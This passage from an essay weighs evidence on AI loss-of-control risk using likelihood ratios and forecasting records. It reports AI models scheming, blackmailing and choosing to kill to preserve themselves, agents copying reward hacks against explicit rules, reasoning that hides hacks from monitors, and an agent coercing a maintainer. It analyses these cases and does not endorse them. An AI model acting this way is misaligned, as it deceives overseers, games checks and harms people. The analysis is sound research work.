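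El Louadi also notes that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual research spending grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. However, scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top, whether or not AI is about to speed up its own development. Both sides should have expected smaller gains, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

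Even a result that favours one side usually bears on only one link, so it changes the probability of the whole claim by less than its likelihood ratio suggests. Suppose the minister gives the four links probabilities of 90%, 50%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the ones before it, which makes the whole claim 9% likely. Evidence that is three times as likely if training leaves unintended aims as if it does not would raise the second link from 50% to 75%, and the whole claim to 13.5%. If the minister mistakenly applied the same ratio to the whole claim, the result would be about 23%.

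### Six kinds of misbehaviour

In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of evidence that AI systems have "alien drives", which only mostly coincide with being helpful:

- Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, engaged in blackmail and scheming, wrote computer worms and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
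- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They say their theory predicts exactly this, and that people should see the opposite if making AI nice were easy. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is human rather than alien, pointing out that Hitler was a real person. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that most chatbots, like most people, are not wildly antisemitic.

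The three theories are that AI systems have alien drives, that they have human drives, and that developers can easily make them nice. The listed misbehaviour is evidence against the third, at least in its simplest form. It helps much less in distinguishing the first two, because the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing and their misbehaviour would probably look human whatever caused it.

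It isn't clear how much that distinction matters for loss of control, since the second link requires aims that nobody intended, whether or not they are strange. Barnett and colleagues think it matters a lot. They note that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour enhancing human intelligence, and argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AI that is morally similar to humans. But people with great power have a poor record, so moral similarity to humans is only limited reassurance.

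How much the list should move someone who had no view beforehand depends on whether its six items are independent. Suppose each item is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the items were independent, the combined ratio would be 2^6, or 64, and the minister's probability for the claim would rise from 10% to 88%. If they all had one cause, such as training that rewards whatever wins approval, they would count for about as much as one item, and the probability would rise to 18%. At least the cheating and the sycophancy seem like they could share that cause.

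Yudkowsky and Soares also chose the six behaviours after the fact, from several companies' models and a huge number of conversations. A sceptic who thinks AI is fairly easy to make safe, with some embarrassing mistakes along the way, would have expected that somebody could compile such a list. A fairer test would be to name the behaviours in advance and count how often they occur in the next generation of models.

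### What good behaviour is worth

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu counter the list by pointing to the good behaviour that millions of users see every day. Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that it happens, but the two sides disagree about how likely that behaviour would be if the claim were true.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose a system with the aims its developers intended has a 99% chance of getting through a year of ordinary use without being caught doing anything sinister. Barnett and colleagues think the alien-drives theory most naturally predicts visible plotting, so they might give a system with bad aims only a 20% chance of the same clean record. A clean year should then lower the minister's estimate that the system has bad aims from 10% to about 2%. Yudkowsky and Soares, who give little weight to trained friendliness, might put that chance at 95%, in which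 case a clean year should lower the minister's estimate only from 10% to 9.6%.

With the second set of numbers, a year that turned up something sinister would be five times as likely if the claim were true (5% against 1%), and it would raise a 10% probability that the claim is true to about 36%. So it can be consistent to treat rare misbehaviour as strong evidence and ordinary good behaviour as very weak evidence. But anyone who does this needs a reason to think the 95% is about right, other than that the theory requires it.

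Researchers can look for such a reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that the honesty of some existing models depends on whether the grader rewards it, rather than on what their developers want. This tendency grew during one production run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for its outputs. It was also much stronger in models that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in their grading.

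A model like this would behave well under supervision regardless of how it behaved unsupervised. This supports the higher figure but not the rest of the alien-drives theory, because a tendency to please the grader is very different from a plan to take over.

### Cheating among AI agents

In November 2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the second and fourth links in 17 experiments on how AI agents that write software pick up cheating from one another. Before each experiment, Vaid committed to a written protocol that specified the design, the sample size, the main outcome and a predicted range for each hypothesis.

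The experiments used 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code to suit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could therefore pass every test only by breaking these instructions.

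Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When he put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

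Seeing someone else cheat had a larger effect. Among agents who could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Catching the cheat didn't fully solve the problem. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too.

For the second link, this is evidence that training can leave agents with a tendency to go for a passing mark even when that breaks an explicit rule. But Vaid thinks the agents copied mainly because they took acceptance as permission, which they often gave as their reason. When he added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. An agent that misjudges the limits on what it may do is probably easier to correct than one that disregards them. Still, 68% is a lot of copying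 for a cheat recorded as penalised by an auditor. Vaid suggests that the record also gave agents a working method, which they used whether or not anyone approved of it.

The cheating did not spread far. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. These results fit the sceptic's prediction in the table better than the believer's.

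Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Its true cheating rate could still be 3% or so, and Vaid notes that other researchers, in a different setting, found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that present methods can't produce a model that follows a rule under this kind of pressure. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report which found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that finding holds up, it also supports the sceptics on the second link.

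The results are less reassuring for the fourth link. A developer who tested these agents one at a time would have measured 7% and had no idea that 94% was possible. But honest agents could reduce cheating by posting warnings in the team chat. With one cheater in a record that didn't show which work had passed, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The warning had to come early, because 82% of agents still cheated if it came after the system had accepted the cheat.

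These experiments don't test whether anyone can build a system capable of escaping, or whether an agent that cheats on a programming test would resist being switched off. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and his predictions were about social influence. Neither side in the argument over loss of control had made numerical predictions about these experiments beforehand, so anyone who now says they expected the result should be willing to predict the next one.

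### When a clean record means little

A fall in cheating is reassuring only if people can still see the cheating that remains. Google found a case where the remaining cheating became harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

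Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's report. During training, solution features associated with reward hacking (earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading) became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks with no sign in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

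If the 26% is a fair measure of how much hacking there was, the number of hacks the model disclosed fell by about 10% while the total rose by a quarter. Someone who counted only the disclosed hacks would have reported modest progress.

The figures also show how much a clean record should reassure a reviewer. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model cheated on some task, then reads its reasoning and finds no mention of hacking. If the model never mentions hacking when it solves a task honestly, the reviewer's estimate should fall to about 10% at the start of the run, but only to about 27% by the end. If the model never disclosed its hacks, the estimate should stay at 50%.

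This is evidence about the fourth link, specifically about noticing. The penalty discouraged disclosure, so training favoured reasoning without it, whether or not the model planned to hide anything. Google spotted the problem by looking at the solutions as well as the reasoning, so the episode doesn't show that monitoring is hopeless. Dragan and Popa (2026) give it in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

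They also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The same arithmetic applies to the sabotage result, which is much stronger evidence if the tests would have caught most sabotage than if they would have missed it. A developer who wants credit for a clean result should therefore also plant sabotage and publish how much the tests caught.

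### From today's models to stronger ones

All these results come from systems that people can still switch off. Yudkowsky and Soares think the central difficulty is that engineers can test their methods only before an AI is powerful enough to defeat humanity, and the methods must then work on the first try once it is. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that findings from current systems may not transfer to more capable ones, but think such findings can still narrow down parts of the problem if researchers state what they are assuming when they extrapolate.

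Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that there will be a sharp divide between AI that people can control and AI that they can't. They compare future AI with Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which the systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can see what goes wrong and correct it. They point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through this kind of correction, without anyone discovering a general solution.

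If they are right, each generation of models is a reasonable guide to the next, and repeating the same tests on successive models is one of the most useful things anyone can do. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents might be an early example of the middle stage. A good trend in the results is strong evidence against the more ordinary worry that models will get steadily harder to control, but it does little to rule out a system that holds back until it is likely to succeed.

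Tests can also make a risk look larger than it is. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic itself, in which its researchers looked for serious misbehaviour. This is a sensible way to find out what a model might do, but because the scenarios were built to provoke misbehaviour, the rate in them will overstate the rate in ordinary use.

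Cases from outside the laboratory help show whether the scenarios are realistic. In one that Anthropic cites, an autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used graphics library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. So an agent can try to coerce someone without a researcher setting up the situation, though one case is little evidence of how often this happens.

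### Survivors' records

The historical record may have a gap of its own. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so survivors will tend to see fewer catastrophes in their past than the true risk would lead them to expect. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. (The word refers to observers and has nothing to do with the AI company.)

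In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens with probability P, and if it happens, people survive it with probability Q. Among the histories that still have people in them, the share that contain a catastrophe is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Let P be the probability that a catastrophe occurs, and Q the probability that humanity survives it if it does. If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the chance that survivors have a catastrophe in their past is about 9%. Survivors who treated their own past as a fair sample would badly underestimate the danger. If Q is zero, survivors will never find a catastrophe in their past, however large P is.

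Someone who accepts this could say that humanity's survival is no evidence about extinction from AI, even against a theory that gave a 10% chance of it every year. Critics think this goes too far. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow does not bias risk estimates in the way people have claimed. An older example from the philosopher John Leslie helps to show why. A firing squad of fifty marksmen shoots at a prisoner, and they all miss. The prisoner could never have observed the alternative, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, because survival was so much more likely if they did. Similarly, people are more likely to live through ten years if those years were not very dangerous, so they may count their survival as evidence that the danger was low.

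The critics seem to have the stronger argument, but the dispute makes little difference to AI at the moment. Systems that might threaten everyone are very new, if they exist at all, so there is little track record to dispute. The shadow also hides only disasters that leave no observers. People could survive a permanent loss of control and know that it had happened. They can also count smaller failures, such as an agent that copies itself without permission or a shutdown that doesn't work the first time.

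## Estimating the odds when no forecast can be checked

Using evidence to raise or lower a probability requires a starting probability. In the earlier examples, the minister started with a 10% chance that the loss-of-control claim is true, but that figure was only an illustration. A real minister would need an actual estimate, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on any of these estimates. They don't object to the estimates as academic work, or to companies using them for their own decisions. But a government that restricts people has to explain why, and it can't do that by quoting a forecaster's 10% unless the forecaster can say where the number came from.

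### Where a probability could come from

Most risk estimates come from past events. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a car insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it looks at, which is accurate enough to run a business. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it, and none of these comparisons helps much with either question.

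A good model can make up for missing precedents. Nobody has watched an asteroid big enough to threaten humanity hit the Earth, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help scientists work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable model for AI. Some researchers assume that AI needs about as much computation as a human brain to match people, and use that to estimate when it will. The assumption is shaky, and the method can't be used to estimate whether people could control such an AI.

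Forecasters are left with their own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". This seems right about the risk claim as a whole but too pessimistic about some of its parts. Researchers can count how often agents break rules and how often monitors catch them. But nobody has such counts for whether people could regain control after an AI escaped, so any estimate of the overall risk still depends on a guess.

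### What forecasters have said

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record on shorter-term questions). They spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

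Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation rather than quantitative models. One idea was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

These figures are now four years old, and a later study found an even wider gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger tried to work out why. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds, but they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

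The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would do severe harm, such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the sceptics gave 30%. So at least some of the dispute is about when the harm would come and whether humanity could recover from it, rather than whether AI is dangerous.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, and in May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the tournament's, because such a catastrophe could leave most people alive.

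### Why a good track record doesn't settle it

People usually decide which forecaster to trust by checking each one's earlier forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how badly this can work for rare events.

Two forecasters, F and G, predict separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of ten thousand. How many forecasts would each have to make before there was a 95% chance that F had the better score?

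Telling F from G takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts by the logarithmic score and about a trillion by the Brier score. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

The numbers are so large because F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up 1% of the total. Even when one of those events doesn't happen, G loses only about 0.01 points under the logarithmic score, and F loses slightly less. Luck affects the scores far more, since a forecaster loses 2.3 points each time an event they gave 10% happens. The error is even harder to detect with the Brier score, because squaring a small number makes it much smaller.

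If G's floor is ε, the gap between their average scores is roughly ε² by the logarithmic score and ε³ by the Brier score. The effect of luck on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, N, so N has to be roughly:

- logarithmic score: 1/ε⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100 million
- Brier score: 1/ε⁶ = 1/0.01⁶ = 1 trillion

This rough calculation leaves out constants, and including them raises the first figure to about two billion. But the result also depends on F and G forecasting different events, so either may get a luckier set. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough by either score.

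Checking only the lowest forecasts is an even quicker way to detect overestimation. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, when the true chance of each is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of overestimation undetectable. Their broader point still holds, because a forecaster who is accurate about 300 rare events may be wrong about AI if those events are nothing like losing control of it.

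According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by September 2025. Forecasters' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their views on extinction. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that anyone who trusts the extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters have outperformed subject experts in past research. The tournament results so far give little support to that preference.

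They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They argue that the logarithmic score also gives unsure forecasters a reason to estimate high, since the penalty is infinite if they assign zero probability to something that then happens. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report the average, about 0.5%, which is also the right number for weighing expected harm.

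### Doing without a number

A minister who ignores every estimate because each one is a guess still has to decide whether to sign the bill. Leaving it unsigned has the same effect as deciding that the risk is too small to justify the bill, even if no one wrote down a probability.

The blogger Scott Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the mistake of arguing that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of this mistake. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw what printing or fossil fuels would do, that existential risk from AI is a "distant possibility" like every other imagined future, and that people should "take the plunge".

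Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that would be little reason to relax. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance wouldn't help either, since anyone could lower the estimated danger by adding harmless possibilities to the list.

Past events don't settle the question either. Someone could say that about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture have failed to wipe out humanity. Alexander replies that human ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species about a dozen times, and that the new species wiped out the old one each time. (That is a simplified account of human evolution, but it does show how much depends on the choice of comparison.)

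Alexander also says that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50% chance, but this can't be a general rule. If nobody knows what a bloxor is, "all bloxors are red", "all bloxors are blue" and "all bloxors are green" can't each have a 50% chance. He might be a little unfair to Cowen, who could be read as making much the same argument from the history of technology as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu.

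Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy, because they never say the risk is low. But they do say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate these things. They also recommend policies that would help on balance even if the risk is negligible, and the same commenter suggested that policies should also help if the risk is high.

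### Most forecasters expected too little progress

Forecasts about AI capabilities can be checked, and many have been too low. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

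The writer Benjamin Todd found the same pattern more recently when he scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but it reached 94% by September.

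AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

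Not every forecast was too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that another group's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. For example, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd thinks his own forecast of AI company revenue for the end of 2026 might prove too high, though still within the range he gave. He and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

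Forecasters have also changed their minds in response to events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared answers given nine months apart and found that both groups had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts.

None of this shows that people have underestimated the chance of catastrophe. Capability is only the first step in the argument for loss of control, and someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether people can control it. Forecasters also don't reliably err in the same direction on different subjects. The tournament participants who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 were 32 to 60 times the actual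 amount.

Faster progress should still raise the estimate of anyone who thinks it makes AI more dangerous. Suppose an expert holds the median views from the 2026 survey, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely. That expert's overall estimate is 6%. Becoming certain that progress will be rapid would raise it to 10%, a substantial change but not enough to persuade a sceptic.

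### How often past warnings were wrong

Some people rely on history instead of forecasts, arguing that experts are always raising alarms and that the alarms are usually false. Hansen and Tickner tested this for the European Environment Agency in 2013, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They interviewed experts and searched books, articles and websites for environmental and health regulations that someone had called unnecessary, and collected 88 cases. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk didn't exist.

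| What Hansen and Tickner concluded | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

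Besides swine flu, the false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize.

The figure of 4 in 88 understates the share of warnings that are false. Among just the real risks and false alarms, the share is 4 in 32, or about 13%. If every unsettled case turned out to be a false alarm, it would be 36 in 64, or 56%. The definition also excludes the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, because no government withdrew the vaccine, even though the claim led some parents in Britain not to vaccinate their children.

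Most of the cases came from a few writers who were looking for overreactions, so they should include more false alarms than a random sample of regulations would. Surprisingly few of them turned out to be false alarms. But Hansen and Tickner point out that regulators usually demand a lot of evidence before acting. If they acted on weaker evidence, as precaution about AI would require, more of their alarms would probably be false.

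Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are much rarer than real dangers that people ignored. Their review can't show this, because nobody has a full list of past warnings to count. The agency's other case studies were mostly of ignored warnings, because it had set out to study those.

### Four warnings

Hansen and Tickner judged ozone depletion and asbestos in schools to be real risks, though critics had called both false alarms. In 1974, chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. In 1985, scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to phase the gases down. Governments had a measurable sign of damage while most of the harm was still avoidable. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos harmed workers, but Britain didn't ban the last type until 1999.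 The evidence came early enough to prevent most of the deaths, but people were slow to act on it.

By contrast, the swine flu epidemic that US officials feared in 1976 never came. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died, and the virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. A new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and one seemed due under two popular theories about flu cycles. President Gerald Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal.

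Hansen and Tickner think it is far from obvious, even with hindsight, that vaccinating everyone was the wrong decision. But officials could have taken some signs of doubt more seriously. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic.

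The year 2000 computer problem is harder to classify. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have confused 2000 with 1900. Governments and companies spent billions of dollars fixing them, and very little went wrong.

### When prevention works

People disagree about whether the Y2K computer bug was a serious threat because successful prevention and a false alarm both end with nothing happening. This is often called the prevention paradox. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to find out what happens without the prevention.

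Vaccination can't explain why the swine flu epidemic never came, because only about one in five Americans got the vaccine and the virus didn't reappear anywhere else in the world that winter. The year 2000 problem is harder to judge. Programmers could test an unrepaired program by setting its clock forward, which showed that many of the faults were real, but not how much damage they would have done together. Sceptics point out that some countries that did much less to prepare also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on computers and used software that others had already fixed.

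Prevention distorts any list of past warnings. People can usually prove that an alarm was false if prevention failed or was incomplete, as with swine flu. If prevention was thorough, a true warning may stay in dispute permanently, and critics can count it as an overreaction. Supporters of a false warning can just as easily claim credit for preventing something that would never have happened.

AI developers could collect some of the missing evidence by testing the same model with and without a safeguard in a sealed environment, or by recording each attempt at misbehaviour that the safeguard blocks. They would learn whether the safeguard prevents ordinary failures, but not whether it had prevented a permanent escape, because nobody could safely remove it to see if the model would escape.

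### What a minister can do with the numbers

A minister can start by asking for the range of estimates and the reasons behind them rather than an average, because a policy shouldn't depend on which formula is used to combine the estimates. Averaging the 20% and 0.12% from the two groups that disagreed gives about 10%, while the geometric mean, another common way of combining forecasts, gives about 1.5%.

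The minister also needs to know what each forecaster assumed people would do. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a forecaster might give almost no chance to an asteroid disaster because the forecaster expects people to divert the asteroid. Cancelling the diversion because of that forecast would be absurd. The decision should depend on how much a particular measure would change the risk. This is hard to estimate for AI because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, so nobody knows what the risk would be without any effort to reduce it.

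It is often easier to work backwards and ask how high the probability would have to be for the decision to change:

flip probability = cost of the measure ÷ (size of the harm × share of the risk the measure removes)

In the swine flu case, the vaccine programme was expected to cost $135 million, and the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of a similar loss, the flip probability was 135 ÷ (3,900 × 0.5), or about 7%. Ford's advisers didn't need to know the exact chance of an epidemic, only whether it was above 7%, and they had some reason to think so. (This leaves out the side effects, which they didn't foresee, and the lives an epidemic would have cost.)

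The same method can show which decisions about AI depend on whose estimate is right. These numbers are invented:

| Measure | Harm compared with the measure's cost | Share of the risk removed | Flip probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory incident reports | 10,000 times as large | 10% | 0.1% |
| Licences for the largest models | 200 times as large | 50% | 1% |
| A halt to training new models | 10 times as large | 50% | 20% |

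With these numbers, incident reports would be worthwhile at either the superforecasters' median of 0.38% or the AI experts' 3%. A halt would not be worthwhile at either, or even at 12%, the experts' 75th percentile. Only the decision about licences depends on which group the minister believes, so it makes sense to argue about the probability there.

The share of the risk that a measure removes is also a guess, and it could be negative. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would make AI more dangerous, no probability of disaster would justify those restrictions. The formula also treats the decision as now or never, so it leaves out the value of waiting for more evidence.

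### Tiny chances of vast harms

The result also depends heavily on how bad the minister thinks extinction would be. A minister who considers it a million times worse than a halt, rather than ten times, would have a flip probability of one in 500,000, and one who considers it infinitely bad would support a halt at any probability above zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God even if God's existence is very unlikely, because the possible loss is infinite. They say that some people in AI safety reason similarly by counting everyone who might ever live if humanity survives. If that number were a quadrillion, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction would be worth a thousand lives. A government that reasoned this way would have to give up a certain chance to save 900 people whenever someone described a large enough disaster.

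One safeguard is to limit how much harm is counted, for example by including only people who are alive now. Another is to ignore any risk whose total probability is below some level, such as one in a million. That level is arbitrary, and it has to apply to the whole risk, since otherwise people could dismiss any danger by dividing it into enough scenarios. The minister should also count small chances that the measure itself leads to disaster. For instance, a halt to AI might leave people without a tool they needed to stop a deadly pandemic. Above all, the probability should be based on some reason to expect the harm, not just on the fact that nobody can rule it out.

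These safeguards deal with Pascal's wager, but they don't justify dismissing the risk from AI if the forecasters are roughly right. The superforecasters' 0.38% is 3,800 times one in a million. It implies an expected loss of about 30 million lives, even counting only the roughly eight billion people alive now. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that a 1% chance of a catastrophe affecting billions would justify drastic measures without any appeal to infinite stakes. They answer that nobody has good grounds for the 1%, which is a different objection from the one to Pascal's wager and needs its own defence.

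## Deciding whether to act now or wait

Using a flip probability means treating a decision as now or never, but a minister can usually set a bill aside for a year and reconsider it. Whether waiting is sensible depends on what the minister is likely to learn in that year and whether acting afterwards would still work.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government can either build a dam worth 100, which would flood a valley, or leave the valley wild. Nobody knows what the wild valley will be worth to people in ten years, but 40 and 140 are equally likely. The average is 90, so it seems the government should build.

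If the government waits ten years, it will know whether the valley is worth 40 or 140. It can then build the dam in the first case, which gives it 100, or keep the valley in the second, which gives it 140. The average is 120, so waiting is worth 20 more than building now, minus the benefits lost during ten years without a dam. That 20 is the option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It exists because the government can delay flooding the valley but can't undo it.

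The idea comes from two 1974 papers. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher analysed the choice between developing wild land and preserving it. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

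Economists often call this "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The information has value only if it could change the decision. If the valley were going to be worth either 110 or 130, the government would keep it either way and would gain nothing by waiting to learn which.

People can easily misapply the argument to AI because "waiting" changes its meaning. For the valley, waiting means not building, whereas in debates about AI regulation it usually means leaving developers free to build. The 1974 papers support holding back a project whose harm would be permanent, which in this case is the technology rather than the law.

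*Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) helps to identify a complication. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the consequences of development would arrive with time, whatever the government decided. That is reasonable for a valley, but much of what people know about AI comes from building more capable systems and watching what they do, so a government that stopped development would also slow down the learning. Researchers could still study existing models during a halt, but they might learn less than they had hoped.

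### Policies can be hard to undo as well

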